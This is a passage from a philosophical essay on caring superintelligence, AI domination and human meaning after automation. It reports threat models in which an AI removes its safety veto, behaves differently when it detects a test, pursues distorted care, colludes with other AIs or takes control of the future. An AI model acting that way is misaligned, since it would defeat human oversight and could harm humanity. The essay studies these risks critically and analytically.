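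An obvious way to make the child help is to penalise it for neglecting someone. Suppose that helping earns a reward *R*, the child's own task earns *r*, and the penalty is *c*. The child will neglect the person whenever

*r* − *c* > *R*.

If helping earns 3 and the penalty for walking away is 10, the child will walk away for any task worth more than 13. A fixed penalty therefore fails if the child's other rewards can grow without limit.

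Balogh uses a veto instead. Each action gets a score

*g* = 1 − *C*,

where *C* is the lowest level of harm that the child can still guarantee not to exceed after taking that action. The child may choose only actions that score at least ½ or, if there are none, those with the highest score. Its own reward decides only between the actions that remain. If the water is poisoned and two steps are left, the child has to replace the water at once, because waiting a step would leave too little time to help safely.

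Balogh proves that under certain conditions this restraint persists after the mother leaves, when new people arrive, and however much the child's own reward increases. In experiments, networks that kept learning under a protective rule caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

The conditions are demanding. The thirsty world contains only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh defined in advance what counts as harm. The child's model of the world must be correct, and the veto must stay protected. Balogh does not show in general whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, which is the part of Hinton's proposal that most needs support. A superintelligence would meet situations that nobody had listed and might well be able to remove the veto.

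Another of Balogh's results suggests that care does not develop by itself, so someone has to build it in. If neither a network's objective nor its information depends on what happens to other people, it learns exactly the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful.

Hinton's views raise a moral problem about doing so. He believes AI is already conscious, though his fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, deny it. According to Fabbretti, Hinton also thinks it would be hypocritical to give beings more intelligent than us fewer rights than we have. If he is right about consciousness, his plan is to create conscious beings that put our welfare above their own. They might be glad to, as many mothers are, but we would have designed them to feel that way.

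### Whether AI would love its makers

People who hope that AI will look after its makers out of affection are relying on a much rarer kind of care than Hinton is. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that parental care is nearly universal among mammals and birds, but offspring look after their parents in only a handful of species, which don't even include all primates.

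Yudkowsky and Soares trace the human habit of caring for parents to particular features of our evolution. Large brains gave humans a long childhood, which they spent in groups that hunted and shared food. Children could help with childcare well before they reached their prime, and old people could pass on vital knowledge. Someone who kept a parent alive therefore gained help raising younger siblings or their own children, and the genes behind this behaviour spread. None of these causes is likely to apply to AI.

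Such care is rare, which shows that evolution seldom produces it, but developers can aim for it. People bred dogs from wolves, and many dogs are devoted to their human owners. However, wolves were already social, breeders had thousands of years to choose the friendliest puppies, and they never had to breed a dog that could outwit them.

Another hope is that AI will learn concern for others from human culture, since its training data contain many stories of people caring for parents, children and strangers. But the data also contain plenty of cruelty. Hinton would choose the material more carefully, and told Zhao that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

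Yudkowsky and Soares expect human preferences to influence an AI's preferences only in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way". Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people mostly came to want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex, and many now use contraception. An AI trained to love its makers might likewise end up wanting something that merely went along with love during training.

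Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs that care about people in distorted ways, much as a mother who cared only about stopping her baby's crying could sedate the baby. One such AI might keep people alive against their will. Another might stop them from having children and make the last generation modestly comfortable, while taking the rest of the universe for itself.

Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can test a model and retrain it when its care looks wrong. But Fabbretti cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently. Some differences in what AIs want might not show up in any test. An AI that wanted people to thrive and one that only wanted them to be comfortable could give the same answers for years, until the AIs had the power to decide whether there should be any more children.

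### Reasons for an AI that does not care

*Epistle to the Successor*, by Chakrabarti (2025), tries to persuade an AI that neither loves nor hates people. It is a letter to a future AI, revised from a 2023 version by James Miller and colleagues, and Chakrabarti hopes that it will find its way into training data. Its main reasons for sparing humanity are prudential:

- The AI may later discover a use for people, and bringing them back would be costly.
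- It may be in a simulation that its makers are using to test it.
- Aliens or rival AIs may judge it by how it treated its makers.
- It may one day create AIs that it cannot fully control and that could harm it, and would want them to follow a norm of sparing their creators.

The letter adds that keeping people would be cheap. If *p* is the chance that destroying humanity would turn out to be a mistake, *L* is what the AI would then lose, and *c* is the cost of keeping people, a purely selfish AI should spare them when

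*p* × *L* > *c*.

The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so *c* would be a tiny part of the resources of an AI that could use all the Sun's light. Even a very small *p* might then be enough.

But remote possibilities can count for or against sparing humans. Aliens might admire an AI for sparing its makers, or they might prefer that it had removed a dangerous species. An AI that wanted people only in case they proved useful could keep a few hundred and freeze some embryos. And if an AI became confident that nobody was testing it, much of the case for restraint would disappear.

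Chakrabarti admits that the attempt is probably unrealistic and that the AI will already know these arguments and may be able to refute them. In a footnote, Chakrabarti concedes that the norm about creators comes from the experience of short-lived humans who resemble each other, and that it will probably not apply to an AI without major changes. Still, writing the letter takes almost no effort, and it could conceivably influence an undecided AI.

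The letter pleads with the AI not to kill people, enslave them or increase their suffering, but its definition of "replacing" humanity does not include taking control of the future. An AI could therefore find every argument in the letter convincing and still take that control.

### The pets of kind owners

Someone can have a role in a relationship by being cared for, as a baby does when its parents would not exchange it for a cleverer one. If an AI cared about people in this way, they would have a secure place in its affections. If it only wanted happy creatures to look after, it might replace people with happier creatures.

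The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told the same conference at which Hinton presented his proposal that it was "the wrong way to frame it", and called for AI that "preserves human dignity and agency". Her objection would stand even if AI mothers worked perfectly, because an AI could care about humans without giving them a say.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the fullest argument for a similar view. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Most people who worry about such a future ask how to make the AI friendly. Sparrow thinks that a friendly one would still enslave us:

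1. Someone dominates you if they have the capacity to interfere in your choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. Their power is arbitrary unless you can effectively contest how they use it.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices, and we would be unable to resist it.
4. So a superintelligence would dominate us, even if it was kind.
5. People whom someone else dominates are not free.

The account of domination comes from Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition of political thought. Republicans hold that a dog that can roam the whole house is still not free, because it does so only with its owner's permission and the owner can close the door at any time. On a more familiar view of freedom, the dog is free as long as nobody stops it from going where it likes.

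A government also interferes in people's lives, but it need not dominate them. In a good democracy, it has to justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and they can check its power if they are not convinced. Sparrow stresses that both conditions matter. An AI that patiently listened to everybody's objections would meet the first condition, but not the second if people could not stop it.

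Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would try to please it as dogs try to please their owners. People might not fear an AI with the unconditional care that Hinton describes, since toddlers scream at their mothers without worrying about the consequences. But toddlers are at ease partly because they don't understand how much they depend on their mothers.

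#### An AI that would never want to harm us

Sparrow argues that domination depends on what someone is able to do, whatever their motives, so an AI could dominate people even if it never wanted to misuse its power. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, perhaps because it was designed so that it could never want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and if someone did, it might lock in a mistaken idea of what people's interests are. Hinton's motherly AI fails Sparrow's test because it could stop caring about people, even though it doesn't want to.

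Sparrow's test may be too strict. The soldiers of any democracy could overthrow its government if nearly all of them wanted to, but we don't usually say that they dominate everyone else. One reason is that a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate, many of whom would refuse, and the plotters risk prison if it fails. Domination seems to be best understood as a matter of degree, and a superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation and risked no punishment would be close to the extreme.

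Domination could also be worth accepting. Someone with a cancer that only AI can cure may care more about the cure than about republican freedom. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he says we should see this prospect as a threat, not a promise. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

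### A guardian who enlarges people's freedom

The comparison with pets leaves out how good parents prepare their children for independence. They let a child choose her clothes, then her friends and eventually her career. Cat owners do not prepare their cats for independence, and most have them neutered. An AI guardian could act more like a parent by curing diseases, teaching people whatever they wanted to learn and refusing to make decisions that they could make for themselves. People might then have far more real choices than they have now.

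This is a good reply to the charge that any guardian must treat people like pets. It doesn't yet answer Sparrow, because the AI could take back every freedom it had given. Parents can do that too, for a while, but other people limit their power. A superintelligence would need similar limits:

| What limits a parent | What would have to limit an AI guardian |
|---|---|
| A court can remove a child from a cruel home | A body that can hear complaints and enforce its rulings against the AI |
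| Teachers, doctors and relatives see the child | Sources of information that the AI does not run |
| Parental authority ends when the child grows up | Dates or conditions for returning decisions to people, which the AI cannot change |
| A grown child can move out | Enough land, energy and equipment for people to live without the AI |

The reply could still hold even if people never catch up with the AI. Some adults with severe intellectual disabilities need a guardian all their lives. In many countries, a court supervises guardians and can replace them, so a guardian's power is not arbitrary even though the adult will never be able to take it over. The court can do this because it is more powerful than the guardian.

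Only other AIs are likely to be strong enough to act as the court against a superintelligence. Hinton's idea of AI mothers who restrain each other could help if they differed enough not to fail together and had no reason to collude. But people would then depend on the AIs as a group, much as a peasant might escape a cruel lord only because a neighbouring lord took his side. To be free in Sparrow's sense, people would also need some power over the court that the AIs could not ignore, such as the power to choose its members or withdraw its authority.

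Humans might be more likely to keep the ability to end an AI's authority if that authority lapsed every year unless separate groups of people renewed it. The AI could not then keep power by persuading a single person with the power to switch it off. If the groups refused to renew it, someone would still have to make the AI stop, and human institutions would have less power to enforce that once nobody needed people's work.

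The guardian reply therefore succeeds for an AI that others can still overrule, either because it is not too far ahead of people or because it has similarly strong rivals that answer to people. Such an AI does not meet Sparrow's third premise, so he could accept this conclusion without giving up his argument. If nobody could overrule the AI, people would be free only for as long as it chose, however generous it was. They would have to set up checks before the AI reached that point, because afterwards it would decide whether to allow them.

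## Living well without being needed

An AI guardian might give people every freedom they want and still leave nothing that depends on them. It would cure diseases and mend roofs whether or not anyone helped. Premise 1 of the argument for obsolescence implies that these people have no role, because they do nothing better or more cheaply than the AI. One can deny this by arguing that a human life can matter even if nothing depends on it.

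### Being useful and doing something worthwhile

Being the best, being useful and being needed are different things, and a person can do something worthwhile without being any of them. The holder of a world record is the best at something. A volunteer at a food bank with a waiting list for volunteers is useful, but nobody needs her in particular, since somebody else would take her shift. A newborn needs its parents, though they are seldom the best people in town at looking after babies. A man who practises the cello badly and only for himself is not the best, useful to others or needed, but his playing is still worthwhile.

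If AI surpassed people at everything, no one could hope to be the best, but nearly everyone already lives without that hope. People would also be less useful, and fewer others would need them. These losses would make practising the cello a waste of time only if an activity has to be useful to be worthwhile.

Not every activity can get its value from being useful for something else. A nurse's work is useful because it lets patients go home to their gardens and friends. If gardens and friends were worth having only for the sake of something else, and so on without end, it would be hard to say what the nurse had achieved. Useful work ultimately gets its value from things that are worth having for their own sake, and people could still have those if machines did the work.

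Being useful might be part of living well. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, thinks it is, though he doesn't think being first matters. If aliens had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, he argues, Fleming's life would be no worse, because what mattered was the suffering he ended. But meeting other people's needs makes our own lives go better, so a world in which AI met every need would lack something good. Lederman denies that this world would be worse overall. He thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it "deprives you of the chance to be a hero".

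Lederman compares his dread of such a world to the grief he saw in the Italian valley where his wife grew up. Young people there no longer speak the local dialects, which have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and chestnut porridge. Older people mourn this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. It seems right that people can grieve for something and still be better off without it.

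He also expects to lose the feeling of being part of a joint effort, which has little to do with being useful. He says his own work is in a backwater, but he understands enough of what leading scientists and artists do to have that feeling. He could not feel part of a superintelligence's projects if they were as alien to him as ours are to a cockroach. Most people already can't follow current physics, but they can usually find someone who will explain roughly what it is for.

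### Deep redundancy

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that people in most imagined utopias still have problems but handle them better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left if there were no problems to handle. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose would require human effort.

According to Matthew Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as only "shallow redundancy". A woman without a job could still spend her time getting fit, learning Portuguese and looking after her children. Bostrom thinks a society could prepare people for that with a leisure culture that taught them to enjoy conversation, sport, nature and the arts. In deep redundancy, human effort is unnecessary outside paid work too, including in leisure and care. Tiny robots might get the woman fit while she slept, and an AI might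 write Portuguese directly into her brain.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* says that, on Bostrom's analysis, many activities we consider valuable in themselves have a large practical component. A woman studying Portuguese would still have a reason to study if she enjoys it, but not if she only wants to speak the language.

Parenting is the most disturbing example. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could perfectly replace a parent, in which case you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting", as The Independent quotes him. Suppose a father reads to his daughter every night, but an AI would read with more expression, choose better books and never get impatient. If he loves her, it seems he should let the AI do it.

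Lederman isn't sure. He replies that much of the care people give each other meets small needs, and that the value of giving it may outweigh doing it worse than a robot would. This fits how we treat parents now. Nobody thinks a couple should give their daughter to more patient neighbors, even if she would do slightly better with them. But if she had a fever that only an AI could diagnose, her father should obviously let the AI diagnose it. Parents could therefore keep reading bedtime stories with a clear conscience, but they would lose the parts of parenting where mistakes are serious, which are also where children most need them.

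### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom sets out five "rings of defence" that could keep life in such a world from being futile. Each adds something the previous one leaves out.

| Defence | What it would secure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasure** | A life that feels very good | Any connection between the feeling and something good |
| **Richness of experience** | Beauty and ideas that deserve attention | Anything for the person to do |
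| **Activity for its own sake** | Something to do | A reason to care how it turns out |
| **Artificial purposes** | A goal, and success or failure in reaching it | A need for the goal before someone chose it |
| **Ties to other people and traditions** | Reasons to act that come from outside the person | Any guarantee that others will go on caring |

Pleasure is the easiest of these to secure and the least reassuring, since a drug might provide it to somebody who did nothing but lie in bed. The second defence is better than it may sound, because people with enhanced minds could appreciate music or mathematics beyond anyone alive today, and they would be enjoying something that really is good.

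Philosophers disagree about whether that could make a life meaningful. According to Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people could not do if their efforts were redundant. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, and his own theory allows for meaning without producing anything. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

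Artificial purposes would give people something to strive for. An AI could design a challenge that stretched a person's abilities to the limit, and she might care about it as much as people now care about their careers. But she would know that nothing bad would happen if she gave up. Activities in which people already choose their own difficulties can help show whether that matters.

### The climber and the helicopter

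The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a perfect technological utopia would do nothing but play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", in the short version that The Marginalian (2026) quotes. The full definition has three main elements, which mountaineering illustrates well:

1. The player aims at something that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on a summit. Suits calls this the prelusory goal.
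2. Rules forbid some of the more efficient ways of reaching it, such as taking a helicopter.
3. The player accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

A climber who wants to reach the summit by climbing has good reason to walk past a waiting helicopter, even though it would get her there faster. But if she belongs to a mountain rescue team and a man is lying injured near the top, climbing because she likes the challenge would put his life at risk. The helicopter makes climbing pointless as a way to rescue people without making it any less worthwhile as a sport.

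Deep redundancy would take away more of the climber's reasons to climb than a helicopter would. She may also climb to keep fit, to become braver or to see a view that few others have seen. If AI could give her fitness and courage overnight, and anybody could have the view, her only remaining reason would be the climbing itself. Some climbers would carry on, while others would discover that they had mainly wanted the fitness, the courage or the view.

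Erspamer and Ridge, in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that Suits contradicts himself, because games need inefficiency and his Utopia seems to have no place for it. If everything is available without limit, it is hard to say what an inefficient method wastes. A climber could perhaps answer that she still spends a day and a great deal of effort. Yorke, as summarized in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), objects instead that the ideal is unintelligible because nobody has a clear idea of what utopian games would involve. But in a world where nothing is necessary, almost any activity would count as a game under Suits's definition, including growing tomatoes, and people know what that is like. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", which also covers expeditions to the South Pole.

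### Danaher's case for withdrawing into games

John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) recommends the utopia that Suits imagined. Danaher thinks paid work is bad for most workers because of how employers and markets organise it. It puts them under a boss's arbitrary power, rewards them unequally and occupies their minds even at home, so he would like machines to take it over. But he sees a paradox, since machines able to do all the bad jobs would probably also take over science and charitable work, which people find especially meaningful. He proposes that people leave that work to the machines too and devote themselves to games, families and friends.

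Danaher adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no larger purpose. The skills, friendships and disappointments within it can still be real. He argues that games would let people live like master craftsmen, who do their work well because they love it. The need to earn money distorts this, for example when a furniture-maker has to cut corners to keep her prices down. But customers also give a craft some of its standards. A chair that has to hold a heavy man for thirty years is harder to make than one nobody will ever sit on. The furniture-maker could adopt the same standard as a rule of her game, but she would have to enforce it herself.

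He also argues that people might have a duty to withdraw from some useful work. If self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, nobody should insist on driving among other people for pleasure, and the same could become true of other work. Medicine may be next, since some physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer an AI gave them.

Other philosophers doubt that games could replace what people would lose. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* accepts Danaher's view that automation would deprive people of achievements but rejects games as the remedy. It argues that a life without paid work could still be meaningful enough in other ways. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, questions whether the main value of games is achievement rather than play itself. Children playing tag, for example, are not trying to achieve much.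 If most games are like that, they are worth playing but can't replace a career in research.

### Achievements that meet a real need

Curing a disease seems more valuable than climbing a mountain because people need the cure. Once AI had cured every disease, a biologist could still try to rediscover one of the cures without looking at the answer, but that may seem a sad imitation of the real thing.

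In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), the philosopher Gwen Bradford describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product can be worthless in itself, like being on top of a mountain. The value comes from exercising two characteristic human capacities, the will in facing difficulty and reason in acting competently. A valuable product, such as a cure for cancer, makes the achievement more valuable still. On this view, a biologist who rediscovers a cure has achieved something, but without the additional value of the lives that a new cure would have saved.

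Bradford's account also suggests that solving a problem can be an achievement for a person even if an AI would find it easy. In her example, tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, though nearly everyone else does it without thinking. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the mere existence of AI able to do science, philosophy and art more efficiently would undermine the meaning of human work in those fields. Both can be partly right. If the biologist refused AI's help, her work would be no less difficult for her. But if she had hoped to contribute new knowledge, no amount of effort on a solved problem would satisfy her.

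If difficulty is valuable, it might seem that people should wash their clothes by hand. Bradford answers that most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue, including careers and raising a family. Deep redundancy would weaken that answer by removing some of those alternatives. Choosing to wash clothes by hand is less absurd than it sounds, since people already bake their own bread when they could easily buy better.

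In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2010) thinks that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about or with what attracts them. On this view, difficulty alone would not make an activity meaningful. Someone who loved counting bathroom tiles would have the attraction, but the tiles would not be worth that much love.

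The last part of Wolf's formula makes a large difference here. Once AI had ended illness, a doctor who loves her work because illness is terrible could do nothing more about it, while a man who loves music could still sing, listen or teach a friend a song. On this view, deep redundancy would take the most meaning from people devoted to relieving suffering. It would be perverse to preserve some suffering for them to relieve, so they would have to find something else to love, which can take years and which not everyone manages.

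### Protecting jobs that machines could do

A government could try to spare people this by keeping machines out of certain jobs. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) identify four reasons why people take pride in their work: it supports them and their families, earns other people's respect, uses abilities that particularly suit them to the job, and does some good in the world. They argue that the policy would fail because workers would know that only the ban on machines kept their jobs in existence.

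A nightwatchman at a warehouse that no longer needs one may be punctual and alert, but he would know that his job exists for his benefit and not the warehouse's. His wages would still feed his children, so he might keep some of his pride, though less if the state would have fed them anyway. Cordasco and Véliz also reject stopping AI development, because they think countries would not agree to it and because AI could relieve a great deal of suffering. *All Play and No Work?* gives more weight to the loss of meaning and counts it as a reason to slow AI down.

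A machine might take the meaning out of a job before anyone uses the machine. Suppose a proofreader would work for $40,000 a year because the job means something to her, but would want $50,000 otherwise. Somebody invents a machine that does the same work at a cost of $45,000 a year. No publisher would choose it while she accepts $40,000. But if the machine's existence makes her feel replaceable and she now wants $50,000, the publisher will pay for the machine. The inventor can then make up to $5,000 a year, although the work costs more than before.

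*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which an invention can be profitable even though it makes people worse off overall. Inventors may even have an extra incentive to automate meaningful work that pays less. This depends on wages responding when people lose meaning, and on people losing meaning merely because a machine could replace them, which is probably true of only some proofreaders. Where wages don't respond, people keep the job and enjoy it less.

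### Evidence from people without paid work

The experience of unemployed people seems to be strong evidence that people need work. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) cites the economists Case and Deaton, who studied the rise in "deaths of despair" in the United States. They argue that working-class Americans who lost their jobs also lost marriages, communities and self-respect, and that these losses did them more harm than the loss of money.

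Scripter uses this to criticise the reply that people can find meaning elsewhere. A woman who has spent thirty years becoming a good translator cannot exchange that for gardening, even if gardening is just as meaningful for someone who has always loved it. Her neighbours may also think less of her for not working. But Scripter accepts that unemployment could be much less damaging in a society no longer organised around jobs. Bostrom similarly argues that the unhappiness of unemployed people today is weak evidence about a world where everyone has plenty and nobody has worked for a long time, because the unemployed today lose income and status while those around them keep theirs.

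Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) reports that Bostrom prefers to compare a world where AI surpasses humans in every domain with retirement and childhood. Few people think of a retired teacher or a seven-year-old as a failure for not having a job. One retired reader of Lederman's essay wrote that he spent his days on films, video games and books, did not look for meaning and was happy. But retired people can feel that they have already done their share, and children expect to do theirs later. Neither would be true of a generation that never works.

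Danaher cites experiments with basic income, in which people received money whether or not they worked. Instead of becoming idle, they invested in themselves and their families. This is encouraging, but the recipients still lived among people with jobs and could look for one themselves. Danaher also mentions roughly half a million young people in Japan who have withdrawn from society into their homes. He does not recommend their isolation, and it may be a reaction to the pressure of school and work, but it shows that free time can go badly too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life.

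None of these groups has experienced deep redundancy, because other people still need their help. A retired woman may collect her grandchildren from school, and an unemployed man can help his brother move house. The evidence gives some reason to think people can live well without paid work if they have enough money, respect and company, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how they would live if nobody needed their help with anything.

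### Whether people would still need one another

Older machines have reduced how much people depend on each other. Lederman writes that in the Italian village of Sellero, people born around 1910 washed their clothes at public fountains. Washing machines spared later generations the work, but older people missed the gossip. Each family was better off buying a machine, and no single family could have kept the gossip going by refusing one.

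A neighbour who owns a ladder gives you a reason to knock on his door, and a friend who knows about boilers gives you a reason to ring her. If an AI fixed the gutter and the boiler, you could still visit them both, but it would be easier to put it off. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* predicts that this will happen on a much larger scale. It argues that AI will change society most through tools that serve people too well, rather than through agents that threaten human survival.

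Needing people less can also be good for relationships. A wife who can afford to leave her husband knows that she stays because she wants to, and an old man with reliable transport doesn't have to flatter his nephew to get a lift to hospital. Still, people often meet because they need something from each other, and become friends later. If people didn't need each other for practical things, fewer relationships would start this way.

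Some needs would remain however capable AI became, because they concern a particular person. Suppose you have promised to speak at a friend's wedding. An AI could give a better speech, but it could not keep your promise for you. Traditions can create similar needs. Some Orthodox Jewish prayers require ten men, so when nine have arrived they need a tenth, whatever his skills. Bostrom's fifth defence relies on purposes like these.

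A promise to a friend gives you a purpose that is, in one respect, as real as any that people have at work: only she can release you from it. If you stay at home without asking her, you have let her down. A climber who gets tired can drop her own rule and call the helicopter, so her purpose is more artificial in this respect, even though people made up weddings and prayers too.

Games can create such purposes as well. A relay team needs its fourth runner, even though nobody needed the race. The other three runners lose something if the fourth doesn't turn up, whereas the nightwatchman's warehouse is just as safe without him. People who wanted to go on needing one another could therefore choose projects they can only do together and agree not to use machines.

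All this depends on people continuing to want things from each other. Your friend might come to prefer the AI's speech, or an AI friend. And a promise can't give purpose to someone who is never asked to make one. A shy man who now meets people mainly because his job requires it would lose that contact, and he might find an AI companion much less frightening than a running club. Other people could still invite him, but they would have fewer practical reasons to notice his absence.
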